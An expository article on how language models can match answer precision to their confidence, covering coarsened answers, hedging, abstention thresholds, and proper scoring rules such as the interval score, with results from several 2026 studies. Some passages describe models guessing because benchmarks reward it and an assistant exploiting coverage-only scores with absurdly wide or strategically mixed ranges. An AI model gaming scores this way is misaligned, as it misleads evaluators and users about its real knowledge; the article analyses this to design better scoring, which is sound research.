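Merging requires many answers to each question. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained models to give an appropriately coarse answer on the first attempt. They mainly asked when and where 1,640 prominent people were born and died.

They first drew 20 answers to each question from the model they were about to train. The training answer was the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 agreed on. If the model gave enough usable answers but fewer than 16 agreed on any value, the training answer was "I don't know". This process didn't use the true date, so the model learned to report what it produced consistently, whether or not that was correct. A small additional share of the training used GRANOLA questions, where the target was the most specific correct answer that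 the model rated above 20 wrong alternatives, provided the correct answers at every coarser level also passed this test.

One test question was when the film director David Lean died. Before the training, a model called Gemma gave the date as 20 April 1991. Afterwards it gave only April 1991, which is correct, since he died on 16 April.

#### The value of a decade and a day

Ellinger and Groh scored a wrong answer at −1 and no answer at 0. The score of a correct answer depends on how much it reduces the uncertainty:

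score = log(W₀ / W) / log(W₀ / W₁)

W is the width of the answer, W₀ is the assumed starting uncertainty of 1,000 years, and W₁ is the width of the finest possible answer, one day or 1/365 of a year. The scores for a decade and a day are:

- Decade: log₁₀(1,000 / 10) / log₁₀(1,000 × 365) = 2 / 5.56 = 0.36
- Day: log₁₀(1,000 × 365) / log₁₀(1,000 × 365) = 1

By the same formula, a correct year scores 0.54 and a correct century 0.18. For places, the researchers counted how many of the 1,092 cities in their data fit an answer. A correct country scores 0.51 on average and a correct continent 0.18.

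Suppose a correct day scores 1, a correct decade scores 0.36, and a wrong answer scores −1. If a model is 95% sure of an event's decade and 60% sure of the day, it should give the decade, which has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.36 − 0.05 = 0.29, compared with 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for the day. If it were 70% sure of the day, the day would have an expected score of 0.40 and be the better answer.

The training targets instead use a fixed cut-off of 80% agreement, much like the satisficing rule in people, which can give a different answer from this calculation. If 15 of 20 answers agree on the day and 16 agree on the year, the training target is the year, even though the day has a higher expected score (0.50 versus 0.23, treating those shares as probabilities).

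#### Results for four models

The researchers compared the trained models with several alternatives. For the most demanding one, they took the original model's answers and coarsened any that were more specific than a set level, such as the year. They picked the level that gave the best test score, an advantage no assistant would have in practice. The table shows average scores, and the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

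| Model | Questions | Before training | Best fixed level | Merging 20 answers | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Dates | −0.74 | 0.03 | −0.36 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Dates | −0.24 | 0.15 | −0.33 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dates | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dates | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Places | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Places | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
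| Qwen3.5-9B | Places | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Places | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The original models' answers were often correct at a coarser level but wrong in their details. Coarsening Ministral's dates to the year raised the share of correct answers from 38% to 75%. For the three smaller models, training did better than the best fixed level of coarsening, although LFM's lead on dates was negligible. The lead was clearly larger than chance would explain for Ministral on dates and for LFM and Qwen on places.

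On three other sets of questions, all four trained models gave coarser answers more often when the original model had been less confident, so the training did more than make every answer vaguer.

Gemma, the largest of the four, benefited least from training. After training, it scored clearly worse on dates than the best fixed level. On places, it did better when instructed to give a broader answer if unsure (0.33) than after training (0.17).

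Gemma also abstained much less often after training. On questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, its abstention rate fell from 51% to 3%, while its correct answers rose from 25% to 36% and its wrong answers from 24% to 61%. One likely reason is that "I don't know" was the target for only 105 of its 4,339 training questions about dates and places, compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM. Gemma's answers also tended to agree with one another even when they were wrong. For example, all 20 gave the chemist Harold Urey's birth year as 1898, but he was born in 1893. Ellinger and Groh suspect that the 80% threshold contributed, but they did not retrain the models with a different one.

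The results also depend on the penalty for errors. If a wrong answer scores 0 instead of −1, all four models do worse on places after training than before. So the case for coarsening is strongest where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. None of the four is a frontier model, so it's unclear how much the best assistants would gain from this training.

Fixed levels can also lose information that a range would keep. If half of a model's answers are 1899 and half are 1901, they share no year, decade or century, so the training rule would produce "I don't know", even though "between 1899 and 1901" would be far more useful.

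### Coarsening and hedging

A model can also express doubt by adding a word such as "probably". Ellinger and Groh give the example "probably March 10, 1879" for Albert Einstein's date of birth. The date is still wrong, because he was born on 14 March. The reader also can't tell whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year, and if someone copies the answer into a biography without the "probably", the biography will state a false date as fact. The coarser answer "March 1879" is true and omits only the detail that the model doesn't know.

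However, "March 1879" doesn't show how confident the model is in the month. The two methods therefore work well together, as in "1879, probably in March", which states the year plainly and marks the month as less certain. Ellinger and Groh suggest combining them in future training.

### Coarsening single claims in long texts

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and a model may be confident in only some of them. Withholding the whole text would also withhold those claims. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models split their drafts into single claims and rate their confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen threshold, the model wrote a series of less specific versions, and the system kept the most specific one that reached the threshold. The model then combined the resulting claims into a new text.

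In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had taken such pictures nearly two decades earlier. Bard would have been right if it had given a coarser answer, that the James Webb telescope had taken pictures of such planets.

To measure how much information a text keeps, the researchers estimated how far each claim narrows the possibilities:

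information = 1 − log(n) / log(N)

N is the number of things of the same kind, and n is the number of those that fit the claim. The public database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. "Is a person" scores 0 because it fits everyone.

Goren and colleagues used five models to compare coarsening doubtful claims with deleting them. When both methods kept the same amount of information, coarsening reduced the error rate by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for questions on a wide range of subjects.

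A larger test found a smaller benefit. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to draft answers to 2,280 prompts. The answers contained 11,705 claims, and the system could keep each claim, replace it with one coarser version or omit it. A supported claim scored 1 in its original form and 0.6 in its coarser form, an omitted claim scored 0, and an unsupported one scored −1.

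| Treatment of the drafts | Share of remaining claims that are supported | Average score per claim |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Keep or reject each whole answer | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Coarsen or delete doubtful claims | 98.7% | 0.913 |

Most of the improvement came from deletion. The published totals imply that the system deleted 620 claims and coarsened only about 260 (2%). It had one coarser version of each claim, whereas Goren and colleagues used a series, which may explain part of the difference. Both studies nevertheless support treating claims separately. Rejecting whole answers lowered the score well below that of the unedited drafts because it discarded many sound claims.

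### True but useless answers

One objection to coarsening is that a model can always say something true by being vague enough. Under the satisficing rule, someone with no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out would have to answer something like "between 1880 and 1970". Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, argued that people avoid such answers because they also have a minimum standard of informativeness.

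In one of their experiments, 24 students answered 20 moderately hard and 20 very hard questions as if helping a friend. They could make their intervals as wide as they liked, so they could have been equally safe on both sets, but 63% of their answers to the easier set were right, compared with 37% for the harder set. Across the experiments, people who knew little often gave an answer they had little confidence in because a safer one would have been absurdly wide. The results also suggest that people in this situation prefer to say "don't know" if they are allowed to. An assistant should also say this rather than guess, although its developers may be tempted to reward the guess because people like narrow answers.

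Ellinger and Groh tested the objection by comparing their models with fixed replies that are always true, such as that a book "was written by an author". Training increased the share of answers that were correct and more specific than these, from 7% to 33% for LFM and from 25% to 32% for Gemma. When asked who wrote the *Henriade*, a poem by Voltaire, LFM answered "Jean Racine" before training and "a French author" after. The second answer is true and rules out most of the world's writers, but it would not help someone find the book in a library.

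The trained Qwen model answered 53% of these questions correctly, but more than a third of its correct answers were no more informative than the fixed reply. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show this. Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness could make weak systems look trustworthy, and recommend reporting how much detail a system keeps as well as how often it is right.

Coarse answers are also easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could answer "Russia" to a question about someone's birthplace just because the name sounds Russian. Such a guess would show little knowledge of the person, but it could still be useful if the model gave its basis, as in "Probably Russia, judging by the name." A reader who knew that the family had emigrated generations ago could then discount it.

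As with estimates, how coarse an answer can be depends on what the asker needs it for. "A few hundred" may well be true, but if the caterer delivers coffee in urns of 100 cups, the conference organiser still wouldn't know whether to order three urns or eight.

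## Choosing between an answer, an estimate and an abstention

"A few hundred cups" is unlikely to be wrong, but the organiser still has to order a particular number. How far an assistant should commit itself depends on how much worse an error is than saying nothing. Kalai and colleagues worked this out for questions with one correct answer in their 2025 paper that models birthdays as arbitrary facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues developed the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and tested it on four leading models.

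### Why most tests reward guessing

The argument has five steps:

1. Models are unsure of some answers, and web search will not remove every such case.
2. Most influential tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".
3. Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention.
4. Developers use test scores to choose their training data, methods and models.
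5. Developers therefore end up favouring models that guess.

To support the second step, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, which has models repair real software, gives an admission of failure the same score as a faulty repair. The exception is WildBench, where other models grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to unhelpful replies and 5 or 6 to fair replies with factual errors, so a made-up answer may still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

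The third step is to compare expected scores. If a model assigns a 5% probability to each of 20 answers, picking one has an expected score of 0.05, and abstaining scores 0.

Comparing models by accuracy alone can be misleading, as the results for two OpenAI models from 2025 show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate but made nearly four times as many errors. Subtracting a tenth of a point for each error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When Kalai and colleagues told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so abstaining explains GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison.

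The last two steps are harder to prove. Developers do publish these scores and try to raise them, but the group did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether this leads to more guessing. It did show that a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a useful safeguard. Each of the four leading models answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

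### The confidence threshold

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets L = t/(1 − t). The expected score then becomes (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. This t is the confidence threshold.

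| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. Moon (2026) corrects it to 3 in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.

Other scoring rules create the same incentive. A tester can give t points for an abstention and nothing for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one, so the expected score for answering is p − t.

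Stating the penalty matters because no single threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. People sitting exams that penalise wrong answers also know the rules and guess accordingly. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often abstains can score higher or lower than one that rarely does, depending on where the threshold was set.

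### Why the threshold fails for quantities

To apply the threshold to "360 cups", an assistant needs the probability that this answer is right, which depends on how close counts as right. The estimate built from three factors had a 90% range of 230 to 550 cups. If that spread is correct and roughly normal on the log scale, the chances are:

| What counts as right | Chance that "360 cups" is right | Best choice at a 50% threshold |
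|---|---|---|
| The exact total | 0.4% | Abstain |
| Within 10% of the total | 30% | Abstain |
| Within 25% of the total | 66% | Answer |
| Within a factor of two | 99% | Answer |

For example, 360 is within 10% of the total if people drink between 327 and 400 cups. The standard deviation on the log scale is 0.188/1.645, or 0.114, so those limits are 0.36 and 0.40 standard deviations from the centre. The probability that the total falls between them is about 30%.

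The estimate is equally useful to the organiser in all four rows. With a tolerance of 10%, an assistant following the rule would withhold a figure that could stop her from ordering 100 cups or 2,000. The rule would also count "360" and "36,000" as equally wrong if people drank 405 cups. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish errors of different sizes.

### When an estimate is the better reply

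It is more useful to compare what the organiser would do after each reply. Suppose each cup she is short is three times as bad for her as each wasted cup, because tired attendees complain and leftover coffee is cheap.

Each extra cup she orders saves three units if someone would otherwise go without, and wastes one unit if nobody drinks it. She should keep adding cups as long as

3 × P(total > order) > P(total ≤ order)

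The two sides balance when the order has a 75% chance of being enough, so she should order the 75% quantile, 360 × 10^(0.674 × 0.114), or about 430 cups. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to decide how many papers to buy each morning.

If a missing cup costs k times as much as a wasted one, the right number to order is the quantile at k/(1 + k). The formula is the same as for the confidence threshold L/(1 + L), but here it gives an amount to order instead of a rule for when to abstain. Neither the midpoint of the estimate nor an abstention would give her that amount.

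How much the estimate is worth depends on what she would have done without it. Suppose she believed that the total would be between 100 and 2,000 cups, and treat that as a 90% range. If the assistant's spread is correct, the expected costs are:

| Reply | What she orders | Expected cost, in wasted cups |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 830, the 75% quantile of her own belief | 460 |
| "360 cups" | 360 | 170 |
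| "About 360, with a 90% range of 230 to 550" | 430 | 135 |

Most of the benefit comes from having any sensible figure. The range saves a further fifth, because she can use it to decide how much margin to add.

These savings would shrink if the estimate were biased. Scaling up last year's event gives 525 cups. If the attendees drank that many, an order of 430 would leave her 95 short, at a cost of 285. An order of 830 would leave 305 cups over, at a cost of 305, so the estimate would have saved her only 20.

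An estimate is therefore better than an abstention if it improves the asker's decision on average, allowing for the chance that the range is wrong. It is better than a plain answer if different values in the range would call for different actions. If the venue sold coffee only in urns of 600 cups, she would need one urn whether people drank 230 cups or 550, so "one urn" would be a good plain answer. An abstention is right if the assistant has nothing to reason from, or if the asker would probably use the figure for a purpose it cannot support.

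The assistant should also keep the estimate separate from the safety margin: "I expect about 360 cups. If running out is about three times as bad as having some left over, I suggest ordering 430." If it replied only "430", a colleague might take that as the forecast and add a second margin. The organiser may also know that the venue takes back unopened coffee, which would lower the cost of ordering too much but not change the forecast.

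### Looking the value up

An assistant that can search the web or ask someone has a fourth option, which is to find the value. It then usually doesn't need to estimate a documented fact.

The assistant can't look up how much coffee people will drink next week, but it can look for better inputs. Ordering 430 cups has an expected loss of 135 wasted cups, so knowing the exact total could save her at most that much. Knowing the exact number of cups per coffee drinker would reduce the expected loss to about 80. Last year's records would help a little less, because this year's attendees may drink a different amount. Calling the caterer is therefore worthwhile if it is less trouble than wasting about 50 cups.

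An assistant that can search must still choose between an answer, an estimate and an abstention. Kalai and colleagues note that tests of accuracy still reward a guess when a search finds nothing. In that case, the assistant can give its estimate and say that it found no published figure, so the asker doesn't repeat the search.

### Estimates that people could mistake for safe limits

Suppose someone asks how many people a particular lift can carry. An assistant might estimate 8 to 12 from the floor area. That range could be accurate for lifts of that size, but the person may assume 12 people are allowed, or settle on 10, when the true limit is 8.

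A range can't solve this. Under the cost formula, if overloading the lift is 999 times as bad as making an unnecessary extra trip, the right limit is the 0.1% quantile of the estimate. A 90% range gives little guidance about that quantile, which depends on the exact shape of the distribution far outside the range. The assistant should decline to give a limit and direct the person to the plate inside the lift. It could still use "about ten people" to estimate that 300 attendees will need about 30 trips to reach the lecture hall, because being off by a few trips does no harm.

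OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an error a model may make while trying to help. It lists several ways to limit the damage, including expressing uncertainty and giving people the information they need to decide for themselves. For doses and load limits, expressing uncertainty isn't enough on its own, because people can still act on a number qualified with "probably".

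### Whether models act on their confidence

All of these rules assume that a model can estimate to some degree how likely it is to be right, and that it uses that estimate. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024. They made 1,000 SimpleQA questions multiple-choice, measured each model's confidence with no option to abstain, and then asked the questions again with that option.

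GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. Its earlier confidence predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. That figure partly reflects the prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

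To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, by adding or subtracting the pattern that distinguished its high-confidence answers from its low-confidence ones. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest reduction in confidence and 7.0% at the strongest increase.

Following a stated threshold was harder for the models. The researchers told them to pass the question to a better-informed model if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o passed more often as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was as likely to pass as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that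 worked best.

Kalai and colleagues tested leading models from late 2025, which erred in the opposite direction. The table shows the models' average SimpleQA scores when a wrong answer loses one point, which is equivalent to a 50% threshold. In the last column, the model also answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
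|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and the models abstained more at higher thresholds. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at the 75% and 90% thresholds, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Smaller models seem to react more to the mention of abstaining than to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a 75% threshold, they abstained on 20% of questions on average, and on 91% when an added line told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, although the rule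 requires them to abstain more. At the 75% threshold, abstention ranged from 10% to 35% depending on how the rule was worded.

Besides misjudging their own knowledge, the models had trouble applying the threshold. Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether they would give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. Two of the larger models in the study, with 14 billion parameters, did much better on this exercise, but how often they abstained on ordinary questions still barely changed with the threshold.

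Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a similar gap between models' internal signals and their behaviour. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, these signals distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

One alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Terven's group first told Qwen3-14B, an open model, the threshold directly, using values of 65% and 85%. It answered 79% of the questions in a trivia collection and got 43% of those wrong. The group then trained a separate version of the model to judge which answers to release. This system answered only 31%, with 14.5% of those wrong, and the average score rose from −0.14 to 0.04. On a second collection, not used for training, it scored −0.01, slightly worse than never answering.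 The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because it accepted only listed wordings, but correcting the cases that a person reviewed did not change these conclusions.

Moon also had mixed results with an outside threshold. A 50% threshold worked well when he had tuned the confidence scores on similar questions. When he tuned them on one collection and applied them to another with more obscure questions, a 75% threshold gave worse results than the simple "I abstain" line.

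A developer therefore can't rely on an instruction such as "answer only if you are 75% sure", and should test any threshold on the kind of question users ask. It is unclear how far these results apply to estimates, because the experiments treated every reply as right, wrong or an abstention. A model that handles thresholds badly might still give good ranges, and the reverse is also possible.

### What developers ask for

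OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking adds a hedged answer as an option between a plain answer and an abstention.

The ranking alone does not determine when a model should hedge. Suppose a confident correct answer is worth 1 point, a hedged correct answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −3. If p is the model's probability of being correct, a hedged answer is better than none when 0.8p − (1 − p) > 0, which requires p to be above about 56%. A confident answer is better than a hedged one when p − 3(1 − p) > 0.8p − (1 − p), which requires p to be above about 91%. Between those levels, the model should hedge. But if the values are 1, 0.2, 0, −1 and −1.1, the ranking is the same and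 hedging is never the best choice.

Mowshowitz's summaries, *On OpenAI's Model Spec* and *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, list "Express uncertainty" as a default behaviour in 2024 and as a guideline in the version of February 2025. A guideline is the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, and context alone can override it. For example, the assistant may leave out the hedge if a user asks for a single number to type into a spreadsheet cell. Stating assumptions was also a guideline, but avoiding factual errors had a higher status that only an explicit instruction could override.

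Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, summarise the December 2025 version as ranking a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague because it is compatible with any penalty above zero for a wrong answer, and hence with any threshold. According to OpenAI, the update of 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". That title fits the coffee question, since the assistant can estimate the total but has no record of it.

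Instead of ranking outcomes, the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and to avoid being deliberately vague. It also allows Claude to decline openly to answer. Under these clauses, "230 to 550 cups" is acceptable if it reflects what the model believes. Answering "It depends on many factors" would violate them if the model could have given a range and withheld it only to avoid being wrong. Widening the range to 50 to 5,000 for the same reason would also break the calibration clause, because the model would express less confidence than it has.

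The same reply can get different verdicts under the two approaches. Under OpenAI's ranking, the verdict on an estimate depends on how the conference turns out, while under Anthropic's clauses it depends on whether the stated confidence matched the model's actual confidence, which outsiders can only infer from many replies.

### What "wrong" means for a range

Suppose the attendees drink 600 cups. That is outside the range of 230 to 550, so under the 2024 ranking the reply looks like a hedged wrong answer, which is worse than no answer. Abstaining would have been better for the organiser here, because her order of 430 would leave her 170 cups short at a cost of 510, while the 830 she would have ordered on her own would leave 230 spare at a cost of only 230. But a 90% range should miss one time in ten, and the estimate was much better on average. If a developer treated every miss as worse than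 an abstention, a model could avoid the penalty by abstaining or by giving very wide ranges.

Counting a range as right whenever it contains the true value creates the same temptation. With a penalty of 9 for a miss, a calibrated 90% range has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as an abstention. A wider range of 180 to 720 cups, which would contain the total about 99% of the time, has an expected score of 0.90.

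Right-or-wrong marking also ignores the size of a miss. A total of 560 cups would be just outside the range and hardly matter to the organiser, while 5,600 would mean that the assistant had misunderstood something basic. To reward useful ranges, a score must account for both their width and how far they miss. If the reply gave different totals depending on the stated assumptions, such as 360 cups for coffee in the breaks and 510 for coffee all day, a grader should first find out which arrangement the venue chose.

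## How to score a range

An assistant can exploit a score based on coverage alone by giving very wide ranges, but it can also reach the stated level exactly without knowing anything. If it answers nine questions out of ten with "between zero and a trillion" and the tenth with "exactly 17", its coverage will be about 90%. Scoring only by width has the opposite fault, because a single figure would get the best score even if it were wrong.

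Giving a fixed bonus for a hit and deducting points for width doesn't work either. Suppose a range earns 1 point if it contains the total and loses 0.002 points for each cup of width. If an assistant considers every total within a span of 200 cups equally likely, each cup it adds to its range gains 0.005 points on average and loses 0.002, so it should report the whole span. If the span is 1,000 cups, each added cup gains only 0.001 points and loses 0.002, so its best reply is a single number. The assistant that knows less would therefore sound more precise. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993) studied this kind of behaviour in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation* and suggested replacing such combinations of size and coverage with a different formula.

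### The interval score

The usual solution is to make the penalty for a miss grow with its distance. For a range from l to u, the interval score is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance from the range to the true value

The distance is zero if the range contains the true value, and lower scores are better. α is the share of misses that the stated level allows. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each cup of distance adds 20 points. Each cup adds 4 points for a 50% range and 200 for a 99% range. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) recommended the score in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* and traced it to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. Many researchers call it the Winkler score.

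The table applies it to three 90% ranges for the conference coffee. The last column shows the average score if the earlier estimate is right, meaning that the total is centred on 360 cups and has a 90% chance of falling between about 230 and 550.

| Range | Total is 360 | Total is 420 | Total is 600 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 to 390 | 60 | 660 | 4,260 | 1,090 |
| 230 to 550 | 320 | 320 | 1,320 | 410 |
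| 180 to 720 | 540 | 540 | 540 | 550 |

If people drink 420 cups, the narrow range misses by 30, so it scores 60 + 20 × 30 = 660. The range of 180 to 720 did best when a hit earned a fixed reward, but here its extra width adds more to the score than it removes in penalties for misses. The range of 230 to 550 would score 520 if the total were 560, and more than 100,000 if it were 5,600.

### Why the honest range scores best

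Let X be the unknown total. The expected score of a range is

E = (u − l) + (2/α) × E[max(l − X, 0)] + (2/α) × E[max(X − u, 0)]

Raising the upper bound by one cup always adds one point of width. It also saves 2/α points, but only if the total is above the bound. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound with the signs reversed, so the derivatives are

dE/du = 1 − (2/α) × P(X > u)

dE/dl = −1 + (2/α) × P(X < l)

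Setting both derivatives to zero gives P(X > u) = α/2 and P(X < l) = α/2, so the best bounds are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. For a 90% range, these are the 5% and 95% quantiles. They give a minimum because each derivative goes from negative to positive as its bound rises.

In the coffee example, an assistant should keep raising the upper bound as long as it thinks there is more than a 1 in 20 chance that people will drink more than that. This is the same problem the organiser has when ordering coffee, if a missing cup is 19 times as bad as a wasted one.

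A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The interval score is proper, so an assistant can't improve its expected score by giving a wider or narrower range than it believes is right. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals* (Garrabrant, 2018) adds that, for a 90% range, the rule also rewards leaving a 5% chance that the total falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above.

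The even split matters because "a 90% range" is ambiguous. For the coffee total, the shortest range with a 90% chance of containing the total runs from about 215 to 525 cups, slightly narrower than 230 to 550. The total is three times as likely to fall above that shortest range as below it. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that no proper score exists for the shortest range, for kinds of distribution that matter in practice. The same is true if the forecaster may choose any range with the stated probability. A tester should therefore ask for a range with a 5% chance of a miss on each side.

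Brehmer and Gneiting showed that, under two reasonable conditions, the interval score is essentially the only proper score for ranges that the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. The score must treat misses above and below alike, and adding the same constant to both bounds and the true value must not change it.

Gneiting and Raftery used a simulation to show how misleading coverage and width can be. They generated 100,000 values that were sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, and compared three ways of producing 95% ranges.

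| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles that reflect the current uncertainty | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same range every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| The smallest average width for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The methods have nearly the same coverage, and the last one gives the narrowest ranges. But it does so by shrinking its range to a single point when the next value is hardest to predict. The interval score correctly ranks the honest quantiles first.

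### Questions of different sizes

A test may include questions about both the conference coffee and a quantity in the billions. If the true value is a billion and a range misses it by 1%, the penalty at the 90% level is 200 million points. The average score would then depend almost entirely on the largest quantities. It would also depend on the units, since the coffee scores would shrink if the answers were in litres.

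Taking logarithms of the bounds and the true value solves both problems. The width becomes ln(u/l), and the distance becomes the logarithm of the ratio between the true value and the nearest bound. For the coffee ranges, the scores are:

- 230 to 550: ln(550/230) = 0.87, whether the total is 360 or 420.
- 330 to 390: ln(390/330) = 0.17 if the total is 360, and 0.17 + 20 × ln(420/390) = 1.65 if it is 420.

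The log score is still proper. Logarithms preserve order, so the 95% quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 95% quantile, and the best range stays the same. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) average these scores in *QuantSightBench*, a test of models' numerical forecasts with answers ranging from fractions to more than 100,000. *LLMs are Overconfident* uses base-10 logarithms, so a range from 100 to 1,000 has a width of 1. With natural logarithms the width would be 2.3, so scores from different tests are comparable only if they use the same base.

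Researchers disagree about whether errors on larger quantities should count for more. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that they should, at least for epidemics, because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 people die is a worse failure than forecasting two when four die, although both are off by a factor of two. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) reply in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that ordinary scores then give little weight to important skills such as predicting an upswing while case numbers are still low. When they rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on the log scale, the ranking of the models changed. They recommend using the log scale alongside the ordinary one.

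For a general assistant, the case for logs is stronger, because a test of unrelated questions has no common unit for adding up the harm from errors. As a rule of thumb, *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) recommends the ordinary scale for answers of similar size, such as years in the twentieth century, and the log scale for answers that span many orders of magnitude, such as the number of trees in the United States. The log scale fails for quantities that can be zero or negative. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count before taking logs, which handles zeros but noticeably affects small counts.

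### Abstention as the asker's own range

"I don't know" has no bounds to score, but it leaves the asker with whatever she already believed. A tester can therefore score it as if the assistant had repeated the asker's own range. Suppose the organiser has never catered for a crowd and her 90% range is 50 to 5,000 cups. The log score of that range is ln(5,000/50) = 4.61.

| Reply | Total is 360 | Total is 420 | Total is 600 | Average |
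|---|---|---|---|---|
| "330 to 390" | 0.17 | 1.65 | 8.78 | 2.9 |
| "230 to 550" | 0.87 | 0.87 | 2.61 | 1.1 |
| "I don't know" | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.6 |

The narrow range is better than abstaining for any total between about 264 and 487 cups, and the range of 230 to 550 is better for any total between about 191 and 663. So even an overconfident range can be better than none if its centre is roughly right and the asker knows very little.

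This result depends on the scale. On the ordinary scale, the organiser's own range scores 4,950, and the narrow range would beat abstaining until the total passed about 634.

The result also depends on what the asker already expects. For an organiser who expects 100 to 2,000 cups, an abstention scores 3.0, about the same as the narrow range's average. A caterer who expects 450 to 600 scores only 0.29 if she is right. If she then replaced her range with "230 to 550", that answer would be worse for her than no answer.

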